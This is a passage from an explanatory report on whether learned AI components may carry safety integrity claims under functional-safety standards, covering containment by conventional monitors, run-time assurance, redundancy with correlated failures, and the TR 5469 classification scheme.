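Opponents of the restriction can answer that some functions cannot be completely specified. Salay and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people cannot fully define categories such as "pedestrian" by rules and also rely on examples. If so, requiring a complete specification rules out such functions however they are implemented. The choice may then be between a learned safety function and none.

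The numbers from the earlier example show what is at stake. Without any detector, the machine injures someone once in ten years. Suppose that a learned detector misses one entry in 50, a PFD of 0.02:

injury rate = 0.1 per year × 0.02 = 0.002 per year

This is one injury in 500 years, ten times the tolerable rate of one in 5,000, so the detector fails its SIL 2 target. But it still prevents 98% of the injuries, and a rule that banned it from the machine would be hard to defend to the people who work there.

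This argument persuaded several researchers whose work supports the restriction. Salay and colleagues want ISO 26262 to relax its requirement for a complete specification when a function cannot have one. Spanfelner and colleagues would accept a learned function if its developer proved that the remaining risk was small enough. They mention IEC 61496-4-2, a standard for camera-based protective devices on machinery, as a possible model for standard tests. Their analysis shows that the usual chain of evidence is unavailable, but leaves open whether other evidence could be good enough.

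Supporters of the restriction can first argue that a simpler function is often enough. For example, a fixed machine can have a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when something interrupts one. The curtain protects people without recognising them. This argument is much weaker for a robot that shares a floor with carts and boxes, because stopping for every object would make the robot useless.

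They can also ask for as much specification as the function allows. Salay and Czarnecki propose partial specifications, rules that hold for all inputs but do not determine every output. Two of their examples are that a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall and that moving a pedestrian within the image must not change the classification. Developers can use such rules to choose training images, check the finished network, or catch errors while it runs.

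These rules are of limited help for the person detector. The height rule catches false alarms, such as a tall pillar that the network mistakes for a person, but the dangerous error is to miss someone. To catch misses, the developers need a sufficient condition, such as "anything with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs, suitably connected, is a person". Salay and Czarnecki point out that this only moves the problem, because a program then has to recognise heads and legs. The position rule catches misses where the network finds a person on the left of the zone but not on the right. If the network misses someone in a rain cape everywhere in the zone, its answers are consistent and the rule does not catch the error.

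### Using the device without the integrity claim

A stronger answer is that the factory can install the learned detector and benefit from every injury it prevents, but may not count it towards the required risk reduction. NR is a grade for a technique in a safety function at a given SIL, so it does not stop anyone from adding a learned device that is not counted in this way. On this view, "a learned component or nothing" confuses whether to use the detector with how much to rely on it.

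Commercial and legal caution also supports the restriction. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a message to a public mailing list, Kindermann (2025) expects that anyone who had to defend AI in a safety function today would be asked why they took the risk. Kindermann is head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and takes part in the standards work. Kindermann also accepts that a company may one day have to explain why it did not use AI that would have prevented an accident, and reports that some people think this day has already come for applications with simpler inputs.

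Separating the device from the claim has its own drawbacks. Components without an integrity claim usually get less scrutiny. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), a paper on automated driving, warns that safety analyses have traditionally left such components out, although AI in them can contribute to hazards. Workers may also come to rely on the detector. After seeing it stop the machine many times, they may begin to step into the zone without switching the machine off first, much like the drivers who stop watching the road. If they enter every month instead of once in ten years, the demand rate rises 120-fold, which more than cancels the 50-fold reduction from the detector.

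The answer also works only if something else can make the machine safe enough. In the example, accidents must be 500 times rarer than without protection. If the detector is given no credit for that reduction, a fence, a light curtain or another conventional device has to provide all of it. Where no such device exists, refusing to credit the detector means that the machine cannot run, and the original reply applies again.

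## The case for containment: conventional equipment carries the safety claim

If a fence, a light curtain or another conventional device can make a machine safe enough, many engineers would let a learned component handle almost any other function. Under this approach, called containment, a developer only has to show that the simpler device will keep the network's errors from hurting anyone, not that the network is always right.

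Christian Agrell, who directs AI research at the Norwegian risk-management company DNV, argues for containment in Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026). An autonomous ship may misread its surroundings and choose a course that makes a collision more likely. Agrell wants other equipment on the ship to catch the error, for example through independent monitoring or fixed limits that the AI cannot cross. He says autonomous and remotely operated ships already follow such principles, since they must be able to reach a safe state when an important function fails.

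### The safety bag

The IEC catalogue that describes AI fault correction also describes a monitor of this kind, the "safety bag". It runs on a separate computer and follows a different specification from the main computer's. Its only function is to ensure that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions".

Suppose a learned program controls a robot arm that sorts parcels. If the arm puts a parcel on the wrong belt, the action is incorrect but safe, and the safety bag does nothing. If the arm approaches the edge of its permitted area too fast to stop in time, the bag cuts the power. The bag needs no information about parcels, so its program can be short.

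According to the clause, the bag's hardware and software should meet the appropriate SIL, so the integrity claim applies to the bag instead of the main computer. The learned program still performs the main task but no longer performs the safety function, which makes the AI row in Table A.2 much less of an obstacle.

In an early project of this type, the AI was the monitor instead of the component being monitored. Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987) specified a safety module for ELEKTRA, an electronic railway interlocking, which keeps trains off conflicting routes. They wrote the module's checks as 100 to 200 rules in an AI programming language. Engineers could read those rules one by one, which they cannot do with a trained network.

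### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers developed the same idea in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture. It combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple, verified backup, and a switch between the two. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting programs. Engineers have proved a slow program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small checker prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items and then confirms that the list is in order. If the fast program produces a wrong result or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list.

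A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. But a monitor can predict the state the command would lead to. Sha's switching rule is to carry out the command if the system would stay within the range the backup can keep stable, and to reject it otherwise.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses the control laws of the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable.

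Engineers must verify three properties for the argument to hold. Faults in the complex controller must not corrupt the backup or the switch, the backup must always get its computing time, and the backup must work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. A learned controller that shares a processor with its monitor could violate the first two by overwriting memory or using up the processor's time.

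### Acting while recovery is still possible

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that break no safety rule now from states where the system can still avoid breaking one later. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable, so it needs a prediction of what the backup can achieve.

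For a vehicle that brakes in a straight line, the distance it needs is

stopping distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2a)

where v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. A robot cart that travels at 2 metres per second, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and has a delay of half a second needs 1 + 1 = 2 metres. If its monitor triggers only 1.5 metres from an obstacle, the monitor and the brakes can both work exactly as designed, and the cart will still hit the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second.

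The backup must also bring the system to a state where it can safely remain. For a cart, this is standstill. Hobbs and colleagues mention circling for fixed-wing aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft. They also warn that such guarantees come from a model of the system and become invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model. Worn brakes or a wet floor would make the cart differ in this way.

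With containment, the safety argument does not become harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers do not have to repeat it when they change that controller. This removes much of the difficulty with retraining. A factory could retrain its sorting robot every month without revalidating the monitor, provided the monitor's limits and the arm's braking stay the same.

Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless say that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. One reason is that each dangerous error by the learned controller is a demand on the monitor. If the monitor has to intervene every day instead of once in ten years, the demand rate is about 3,650 times higher, and a monitor that was adequate at the lower rate is far from adequate.

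*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a variant of Simplex that replaces advance verification of the backup with checks during operation, and proves that the variant is safe. In one case study, neural networks prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands. This approach allows a wider choice of backups, but safety depends more on the checks.

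### Run-time assurance as an aviation standard

The standards organisation ASTM turned the idea into a standard, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) is mainly for drones. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, the usual approach of showing before flight that each component is sound. The untrusted part is the "complex function", which may be a learned component or any other product that its makers did not develop to accepted aviation practice. Four trusted parts surround it:

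- an input manager, which checks incoming data for consistency
- a safety monitor, which compares the behaviour of the aircraft or the complex function with a trigger threshold
- a recovery function, which keeps the aircraft in a safe state
- a switch, which passes on the output that the monitor selects.

ASTM separates the trigger threshold from the limits that the aircraft must never cross. Crossing such a limit counts as a failure of the whole arrangement, so the designer has to derive from it a threshold that triggers before the aircraft reaches the limit.

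Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the working group, write in *ASTM F3269* that the trusted parts must have the same assurance level that the complex function would have needed. If a flight controller would need the highest level, its monitor, switch and recovery function need it too. For every condition in which the complex function is to operate, there must also be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer must add it or forbid operation in that condition. On this basis, Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, as long as this cannot affect safety.

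The best-documented system in service, Auto GCAS, protects against human error. It is a ground-collision avoidance system that has flown on American F-16s since 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The monitor works the same way whether a pilot or a neural network put the aircraft into the dive.

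Its developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, behind doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to do so. The developers measured when pilots would pull up, and so did not count a recovery as a nuisance if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A monitor that acts earlier has more safety margin, but that margin is lost if its users switch it off.

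### NASA's neural-network flight control

NASA had to solve these problems for a network that kept learning in flight. In the 2000s, its engineers modified an F-15 fighter so that a neural network added corrections to the flight control system's commands, to help the pilot keep control after damage such as a jammed tail surface. Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, reports in the presentation *F-15 IFCS* that the network ran on a separate single-channel computer, while the control laws ran on a system with four redundant channels and were held to a stricter software class.

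The worst case the engineers considered was a "hardover", in which the network suddenly moves a control surface a long way and holds it there. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues) describes a first monitor that had fixed limits on quantities such as acceleration and returned the aircraft to the conventional control laws when the aircraft exceeded one. In a simulated pitch-up hardover, the monitor tripped at 6 g as intended, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a roll hardover, the response was also unacceptable, but the monitor did not trip because the sideways acceleration never reached the limit.

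The engineers then added a "floating limiter", which acted on the network's commands before the aircraft could respond to them. It kept a window of permitted values around the current command and moved it slowly. The network could change its commands quickly inside the window, but a command that continued in one direction soon reached the edge. The limiter then held it there, signalled the network to stop learning, and switched to the conventional control laws if the problem lasted more than a fraction of a second. In the pitch case, the peak fell from 10.5 g to about 2.3 g.

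To check this, the engineers inserted a hardover at every half second of simulated manoeuvres, so a 20-second manoeuvre produced 40 runs. They generally did not fly a test condition if a run loaded the airframe beyond 80% of its design limit. The testing is manageable because it covers the effect of a bad command, not every reason a network might issue one.

The flights also revealed a problem that the limiter was not built to catch. Bosworth reports that, with a simulated jammed tail surface, the network reduced unwanted coupling between the aircraft's movements but introduced a tendency to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections make the swings worse. Only very aggressive flying triggered safety disengagements. A monitor covers the hazards for which someone has written a limit, so a learned component can still cause other problems without exceeding any limit.

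The same gap exists in automated driving. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), existing run-time filters mainly check for problems such as collisions and road-boundary violations. A vehicle could pass these checks and still follow a command that later leaves it unable to complete its route or avoid a restricted area.

### The three patterns in ISO/IEC TR 5469

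ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI published in 2024, lists three ways to build a safe system around a learned component. (It also sorts AI techniques into classes, which is a separate matter.) Egawa and Mariani set them out as they stood in the draft of November 2022:

| Pattern | How it works | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Backup | A detector of unsafe conditions switches from the learned component to a conventional function, which may simply stop the equipment | A conventional function can do the job safely, even if less well |
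| Supervision | A supervisor keeps the learned component's actions within limits | Engineers can determine a safe set of actions, in advance or during operation |
| Redundancy | Several learned components work in parallel, and a voter or similar device combines their outputs | Neither of the other two is available |

Simplex is a backup pattern, and NASA's floating limiter combines backup with supervision. In both patterns, the safety claim can rest on conventional equipment. Redundancy belongs in the list as a last resort, but the argument for containment does not support it because the safety claim then depends on the learned components together.

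Ladkin criticises TR 5469 for treating the AI as a store of knowledge that ordinary software consults. In adaptive control, the network is the controller, so Ladkin argues that any safety function must sit between the network and the parts that move the vehicle. NASA had put its limiter in much the same place.

From August 2024 to March 2025, Fraunhofer IKS and Hitachi applied the report's approach to a simulated industrial robot arm that had to move a workpiece while a person entered its workspace in various ways (*Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion*, 2026). The arm's motion planner had learned by trial and error, which gives no guarantee about its output. The researchers added protective, monitoring and checking measures around the planner and ran 10,000 simulated scenarios. Each measure increased the share of scenarios that ended safely, and all of them together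 worked better than any one alone. The arm also stopped in some scenarios that the planner would have completed safely by itself, but Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable. The results support the design, but a better safety rate in simulation is not enough to support an integrity claim for a real robot.

### When the monitor has to detect a person

Auto GCAS uses terrain data and the aircraft's own position and motion, and NASA's monitors measured accelerations and how fast commands changed. Conventional instruments can supply all of this. No comparable instrument detects whether a person is present, so a monitor that has to find people also needs perception.

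This problem is clearest for the person detector in the machine example, because the detector is itself the safety function. A monitor can detect a wild command from a learned controller, but when the person detector misses someone, its output is the same as for an empty floor. To catch the error, the monitor would have to detect the person independently. If it used another trained network, that network would need the safety function's SIL, and the developer would again have to justify a learned component at that level.

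One solution is to stop for any obstacle, as a light curtain does. Many mobile warehouse robots work this way. A complex program, which may be learned, plans the route and recognises what is ahead, while a safety-rated laser scanner stops the robot if anything enters a set area around it. Another solution is to limit the robot's speed and force so that a collision with someone it has missed does not injure them. Neither method depends on recognising people, so designers can add a learned detector for convenience, for example to slow the robot early and avoid abrupt stops.

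These designs cannot let the learned detector cancel a stop, for example because it classifies the object ahead as a cart. If the detector could overrule the scanner, a person it mistook for a cart would have no other protection, and the detector would carry the safety claim. Containment therefore offers much less when the system needs the learned component to judge that something is harmless.

### Two channels that miss the same people

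A developer might instead combine a learned detector with a conventional sensor that is not good enough alone. IEC describes a suitable voting rule in its clause on diverse programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program. If the system has a safe state, it can enter that state as soon as either version triggers it. Under this rule, the machine stops if either the detector or the sensor finds a person, so an accident requires both to miss.

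Suppose that a heat sensor misses 2% of the people who enter the danger zone and the learned detector misses 5%. The target remains a PFD of 0.002, or 0.2%. If the misses are independent,

both miss = 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

This is 0.1%, half of what the target allows. But if the detector misses half of the people whom the sensor misses,

both miss = 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01

This is 1%, five times the target, although each channel is as good as before. Adding the detector has only halved the sensor's misses, whereas it would have cut them 20-fold if the two channels' misses had been independent.

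Such an overlap can occur without any connection between the channels. Imagine that steam from a nearby process fills the zone during 5% of entries, and that it affects both the heat sensor and the camera:

| Conditions | Share of entries | Sensor misses | Detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 5% | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Clear air | 95% | 0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| All entries | 100% | 2% | 5% | 1% |

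The channels fail independently within each row for a single condition, but over all entries they fail together ten times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates would predict, because the same conditions are difficult for both.

Eckhardt and Lee described this effect mathematically for software in a 1985 paper that IEC cites in its clause. Let θ be the chance that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on a particular input, and p the average of θ over all inputs. For two such programs,

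chance that both fail = p² + variance of θ

The probability of joint failure is p² only if every input is equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common, even if the teams never communicate.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defence task, and the researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. The programs were good, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those, far more than would be expected if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Programmers working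 separately had tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

Trained models can also fail together because their developers often use similar data and methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two wrong answers chosen at random would match only a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. These figures are for language models and do not transfer directly to person detectors, but they give some reason to doubt the redundancy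 pattern.

Egawa and Mariani report that the draft of TR 5469 suggests ways to make redundant components differ, including separate teams and different labelling rules, training data, problem formulations, hardware and sensors. Knight and Leveson's result suggests that separate teams are not enough. Different sensors look more promising because they can change which cases are difficult. Radar can detect people through steam that blocks a camera, though it may have trouble with someone who stands still.

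Whatever the developers choose, they need to know how often the detector misses the people whom the conventional sensor misses. To meet the target, this rate can be at most 0.002 ÷ 0.02, or 10%. If both channels switch the same relay, which has an average PFD of 0.0009, the limit falls to about 5.5%. The detector's overall miss rate is already 5%, so the two channels' misses must be almost independent.

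The learned component is then no longer fully contained, because the heat sensor alone misses the target by a factor of ten. The detector has to supply the rest of the risk reduction, about as much as a SIL 1 function provides. The AI row has a dash rather than an NR at SIL 1, so an assessor might accept this more readily than a SIL 2 claim for the detector alone. But the evidence would have to come from the one in fifty entries that the heat sensor misses, not from the detector's average score on ordinary test images.

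## The case for admission: the third edition of IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TS 22440

Containment stops working when the conventional equipment cannot provide all the required risk reduction, as with the heat sensor that misses one person in 50. Engineers who favour admission would let a learned component supply the rest and count towards the integrity claim, provided there are written requirements for such components. They mostly agree with supporters of the restriction that a trained network has no complete specification and that nobody can review its parameters, but they think new requirements should fill these gaps.

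A developer in the UK can already try to make the case without such requirements. According to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, developers normally show that a system is safe by conforming to standards and recognised codes of practice, but can argue from first principles where none exist. However, each such argument has to be built from scratch, and two assessors may reach different verdicts on the same detector. With common requirements, developers would know in advance what evidence to collect.

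Another complaint is that the AI row in Table A.2, read broadly, unfairly gives a formula with three coefficients fitted to data the same grade as a network with millions of parameters. A better scheme would distinguish between them.

### The three technology classes

ISO and IEC published such a scheme in TR 5469, the 2024 technical report that also lists the backup, supervision and redundancy patterns. TR 5469 notes that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it, and is meant to help developers use AI within safety functions. The report contains no requirements, but Ladkin points out that courts and other outside organisations take IEC's informative documents as a guide to how the profession thinks things should be done.

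TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: developers can build and review it with existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows of methods that would fill the gap.

One product can contain parts from different classes. The C++ libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic are ordinary software, so ISO and IEC put them in class I. The trained model that runs on them more likely belongs in class II or III. CENELEC's railway annex makes much the same distinction.

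The class of the model itself depends on whether engineers can check its parameters. The model can be in class I if engineers set the parameters by hand, or if an algorithm learned them and engineers then analysed and verified them. For example, a developer might fit a formula that estimates a motor's winding temperature from its current, its running time and the air temperature. An engineer can compare each of the three coefficients with the physics of heating and work out what the formula will do at the extremes, so existing standards can cover this component even though it is learned. When the parameters are too complex to analyse, as in most neural networks, ISO and IEC say that developers need other ways to assess the risk reduction, and they call this a major challenge.

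### Usage levels

The second part of the scheme grades what the AI does, using the six usage levels in TR 5469. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions for its function automatically | A network that stops a machine when it finds a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but makes no such decisions | A network that reports a dirty camera lens |
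| B1 | A development tool for a function that can make automatic decisions | A tool that writes the program for an automatic stop |
| B2 | A development tool for a function that cannot make automatic decisions | A tool that writes the program for a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network that slows a robot early, so that its scanner has to stop it less often |
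| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because the designers have separated the two | A network on another computer that counts parcels |

ISO and IEC then combine the two gradings. Existing standards are enough for class I technology at every level, and for all three classes at level D. For class II at levels A1 to C, the developer needs an "appropriate set of requirements", which combines existing safety concepts with additional ones for AI. No suitable set was known for class III at those levels when the report came out.

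This combination has two consequences for containment, the first of which concerns components that keep learning in service. Footnotes to the table allow this only at level D. At the other levels, developers must finish the training before use. (Under the milder main text, developers consider such systems "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C.) NASA's F-15 network learned in flight, and each of its errors was a demand on the limiter. The network would therefore be at level C, where the footnotes rule out learning in service.

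The second concerns complex controllers behind a monitor. ISO and IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, as a learned robot controller does to its safety bag. If the controller is in class III, there is no route for it in the table, however good the safety bag is. Engineers who use the Simplex architecture would find this too strict, because in their designs the claim depends on the monitor. They could try to argue for level D by designing the monitor for the worst demand rate the controller could cause, so that nothing the controller did would invalidate the claim.

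### Classifying the person detector

The person detector is at level A1 because it stops the machine without anyone confirming the decision. The program that runs the network can be in class I, but the trained parameters cannot, because no engineer can analyse millions of them. It is still open whether they belong in class II or class III.

The answer depends on the failure target. The whole function may fail on 0.002 of demands, and the relay accounts for about 0.0009. This leaves 0.0011 for everything else. If the camera and wiring need 0.0001, then

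permitted miss rate of the network = 0.0011 − 0.0001 = 0.001

The network may miss at most one entry in 1,000. Suppose the best available methods can convincingly show only that it misses no more than one in 50. These methods would not be enough for the SIL 2 function, so the network would be in class III. They would be enough for a SIL 1 function with a permitted PFD of 0.05, where the same network would be in class II.

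A component's class depends on the required integrity level. ISO and IEC do not say this, and integrity levels do not appear in the classification table, but it follows from their definition of class II, which refers to the *necessary* risk reduction. A manufacturer therefore cannot list "class II" on a data sheet as a fixed property, like weight. The class also depends on the surroundings, because developers are more likely to find adequate methods for a fixed indoor camera with constant lighting than for a camera on a robot that also works outdoors. A new verification method could also move a network from class III to class II without any change to the network itself.

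### From data to acceptance criteria

To derive the additional requirements, TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages, called the three-stage realisation principle:

1. Data acquisition, which provides the inputs.
2. Knowledge induction, in which the system gains knowledge from data and from people. This includes training.
3. Processing, in which the finished model turns new inputs into outputs.

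ISO and IEC use this mainly to include the data, which has no special place in the V-model for conventional software. They do not intend it to describe the full life cycle.

For each stage, the developer chooses desirable properties, identifies the topics that affect them, selects detailed methods for those topics, and sets criteria for accepting the results. ISO and IEC suggest properties such as transparency, resistance to malicious inputs, suitability for a complex environment, and the degree of human control. They warn that a human supervisor does not always reduce the risk. In their example, a driver who does not know about black ice takes over from an automated car because it seems to be driving too carefully.

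For the person detector, the result might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Stage | Property | Topic | Method | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition | The images represent the people who may enter | Posture, clothing and lighting | List the combinations and stage any that are missing | At least 500 images of each combination |
| Knowledge induction | The network does not rely on accidental cues | Yellow helmets | Change the helmet colour in the test images | No more than one additional miss in 1,000 images |
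| Processing | The function reacts safely to unusable images | Dirt, glare and darkness | Check brightness and sharpness with conventional software | The machine stops within 0.2 seconds |

Such a table gives an assessor something definite to check, which is better than a general statement that the network performed well. To complete it, the developer must also record assumptions that training would otherwise leave hidden.

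But meeting the criteria does not establish a miss rate of 0.001. Nobody can calculate from 500 images per combination how often the detector will miss a person in the factory, and the list of combinations may be incomplete. Getting from the criteria to an acceptable risk is the hardest step, and the scheme gives the least detail on it. ISO and IEC leave it to an overall acceptance argument, for example in an assurance case (another name for a safety case). The argument must show that the criteria agree with general principles of acceptable risk, such as ALARP, under which the risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, or the French principle GAMAB, under which a new system must be at least as good overall as what it replaces.

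### Feedback and adaptive control

Ladkin objects that TR 5469 treats AI as a store of knowledge, quoting a passage in which a *model* holds information and an *algorithm* uses it to produce an output, such as a prediction. Ladkin calls such a model an oracular subsystem.

An adaptive flight controller works differently. Software combines sensor measurements of the aircraft and its surroundings into a picture of the current situation. The controller turns this picture into commands that move the control surfaces, and the sensors then measure the result. The controller does not query anything, and it outputs commands rather than predictions. Ladkin considers this second difference irreconcilable, while acknowledging that the quoted text gives a prediction as only one example of an output.

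Ladkin also disputes the claim that existing IEC 61508 principles can often handle the algorithm's integrity. If the controller is the algorithm, it contains the AI and all the knowledge about the task, and a wrong command from it can cause harm directly.

The final version of TR 5469 resolves much of this. In it, the *parameters* hold the learned information and the *model* is the calculation that combines them with the inputs, which describes a neural-network controller reasonably well. The claim about existing principles now covers only how the calculation is implemented, and ISO and IEC say separately that complex learned parameters need other methods.

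Feedback remains a problem, though. According to a note, the diagram of the three stages leaves out the feedback loops of AI systems that are tightly bound into decisions or that change the situation around them. Every controller is such a system. Suppose a learned controller steers a cart slightly too far to the right. The next camera image shows the aisle from an unusual angle, and if the training images include few such views, the next command may be worse. A test on stored images would not reveal this, because the network's commands would not affect which image comes next. The developer would need criteria for the whole loop, such as how quickly the cart returns to its path after a push. ISO and IEC include system-level testing among their methods, but the three stages do not lead a developer to such criteria.

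The objection is therefore weak against the person detector, whose output barely affects what the camera sees next. It is stronger against learned controllers, and strongest against those that keep learning, which train and process at the same time.

Ladkin proposes properties that assessors could use instead. A subject is *precise* if questions about it have definite answers and *vague* if they do not. A model is *accurate* if its answers agree with the real world, and *traceable* if it can show on request the reasoning that justifies an answer. "Is there a person in the zone?" is a vague question when only an arm reaches over the fence, but a detector could still be accurate about it, and would be traceable if it could also show which body parts it had found. According to Ladkin, a controller has to be accurate for every input within its operating range, whereas a model that other software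 queries has to be accurate only for those queries. These properties would fit easily into the first step of TR 5469's procedure.

### What the third edition covers

IEC circulated drafts of the third edition of IEC 61508 for a vote in February 2025. The draft of Part 1, which contains the general requirements, covers AI in one short item of the scope. Under that item, the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software in combination with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in preparation. IEC calls the grades "software technology classes" and refers readers to TR 5469 for details.

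ISO and IEC had presented the classification in TR 5469 only as an example. In the third edition, the classification would determine which software the standard covers. IEC also planned to add definitions of the classes to Part 4.

The scope of Part 1 mentions class III only in a note about hardware. According to the note, a SIL can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. IEC neither expressly prohibits class III software there nor includes it among the software that the standard covers. A manufacturer might therefore assess a processor for use in SIL 3 functions while the network running on it has no integrity claim, so buyers will need to check what such a certificate covers.

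The draft also keeps the convention that meeting all of the standard's requirements counts as achieving the failure target, which may matter more than the scope. Under this convention, the developer of a person detector that satisfied both IEC 61508 and TS 22440 could presumably claim SIL 2 without having measured a miss rate of one in 1,000, just as developers of conventional software do now. But the convention rests on industrial experience, and industry has little experience with neural networks in SIL 2 functions. The requirements in TS 22440 would have to make up for this.

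The draft of Part 3, which covers software, is less clear. In the scope text that BSI posted for comment, IEC states that the document applies to "software technology class I". After a semicolon, the item lists "software technology class II and III" with a reference to their definitions but no verb. This could mean that Part 3 applies to all three classes, or an editor may have deleted "does not apply to" before the last two. The first reading goes further than Part 1, which does not cover class III software. The second would leave class II software to TS 22440 alone, although Part 1 combines the two documents.

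The cross-references do not match either. Part 3 cites definitions 3.2.14 to 3.2.16 in Part 4, while Part 1 cites 3.2.15 to 3.2.17. In the draft of Part 4, 3.2.17 defines "direct verification", a term for checking the output of software tools. The garbled item therefore looks more like an editing mistake than a deliberate policy, and Part 1 is the better guide to what the committee intended.

IEC's summary of the final text of Part 1 still lists the clarification on AI as a significant change. According to the summary, the new material on AI, human factors and security consists of requirements for hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. The two requirements it cites concern human factors and security, so the substantive material on AI will be in TS 22440.

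### Whether the old AI row survives

IEC has not announced what will happen to the row "artificial intelligence – fault correction" in Table A.2. The 2025 draft of Part 3 keeps Annex A, which contains the tables of techniques, as a binding part of the standard. IEC's summary of changes to the final text lists a new table for management activities in Annex A but does not mention the AI row. The summary for Part 7, the catalogue of techniques, does not mention the description of AI fault correction either. Both summaries cover only significant changes, so these omissions are weak evidence that the row is still there. The Part 3 summary also mentions "data driven systems", but this may not mean machine learning, because the closest annex in the 2025 draft covers systems that engineers configure with application data, such as a controller that reads its limits from a table.

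If the row stays unchanged, it would not conflict with the new scope on the narrow reading. On the broad reading, Part 1 would admit a class II person detector to SIL 2 while Part 3 advised against it. This would not be a strict contradiction, since NR is not a ban, but the developer would have to satisfy TS 22440 and also justify using AI at all. Even the motor-temperature formula in class I might need that justification. IEC could avoid the problem by deleting the row or stating that it covers only fault correction.

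The Part 3 summary also includes new requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that nothing else has broken. These requirements would presumably apply whenever a developer retrained a person detector.

### ISO/IEC TS 22440

TS 22440 is meant to turn the ideas of TR 5469 into requirements. It began as a single project for requirements and guidance, but since May 2024 the committee has been developing these as separate parts. There are now three:

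- Part 1 contains the requirements. According to the project notice from DIN, the German standards body, developers should use it together with the functional-safety standards for their application.
- Part 2 contains guidance on the same subjects, as BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes it.
- Part 3 contains examples of application. Its scope, as posted by BSI, covers all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning, and includes general considerations on how security threats can affect safety.

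All three parts of TS 22440 cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a development tool. The specification will therefore be relevant both to developers who choose containment and to those who want an integrity claim for the learned component.

A joint working group from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508 is writing the series. Their collaboration should help prevent another entry as ambiguous as the AI row in Table A.2.

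The published scopes do not mention integrity levels. This is the most important gap in what is publicly known about TS 22440, since the argument over AI is mainly about SIL 2 and above. The working group could set a highest permitted SIL for class II components or demand stronger evidence at each higher level, as Part 3 of IEC 61508 does for conventional techniques. It could also leave the matter to the assessor. A maximum SIL would be the easiest to apply, but it might exclude a simple, well-tested component along with the complex ones. If the group left the decision to assessors, developers would still not know in advance what evidence they needed, and removing that uncertainty was a main reason for writing requirements.

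### Progress by December 2026

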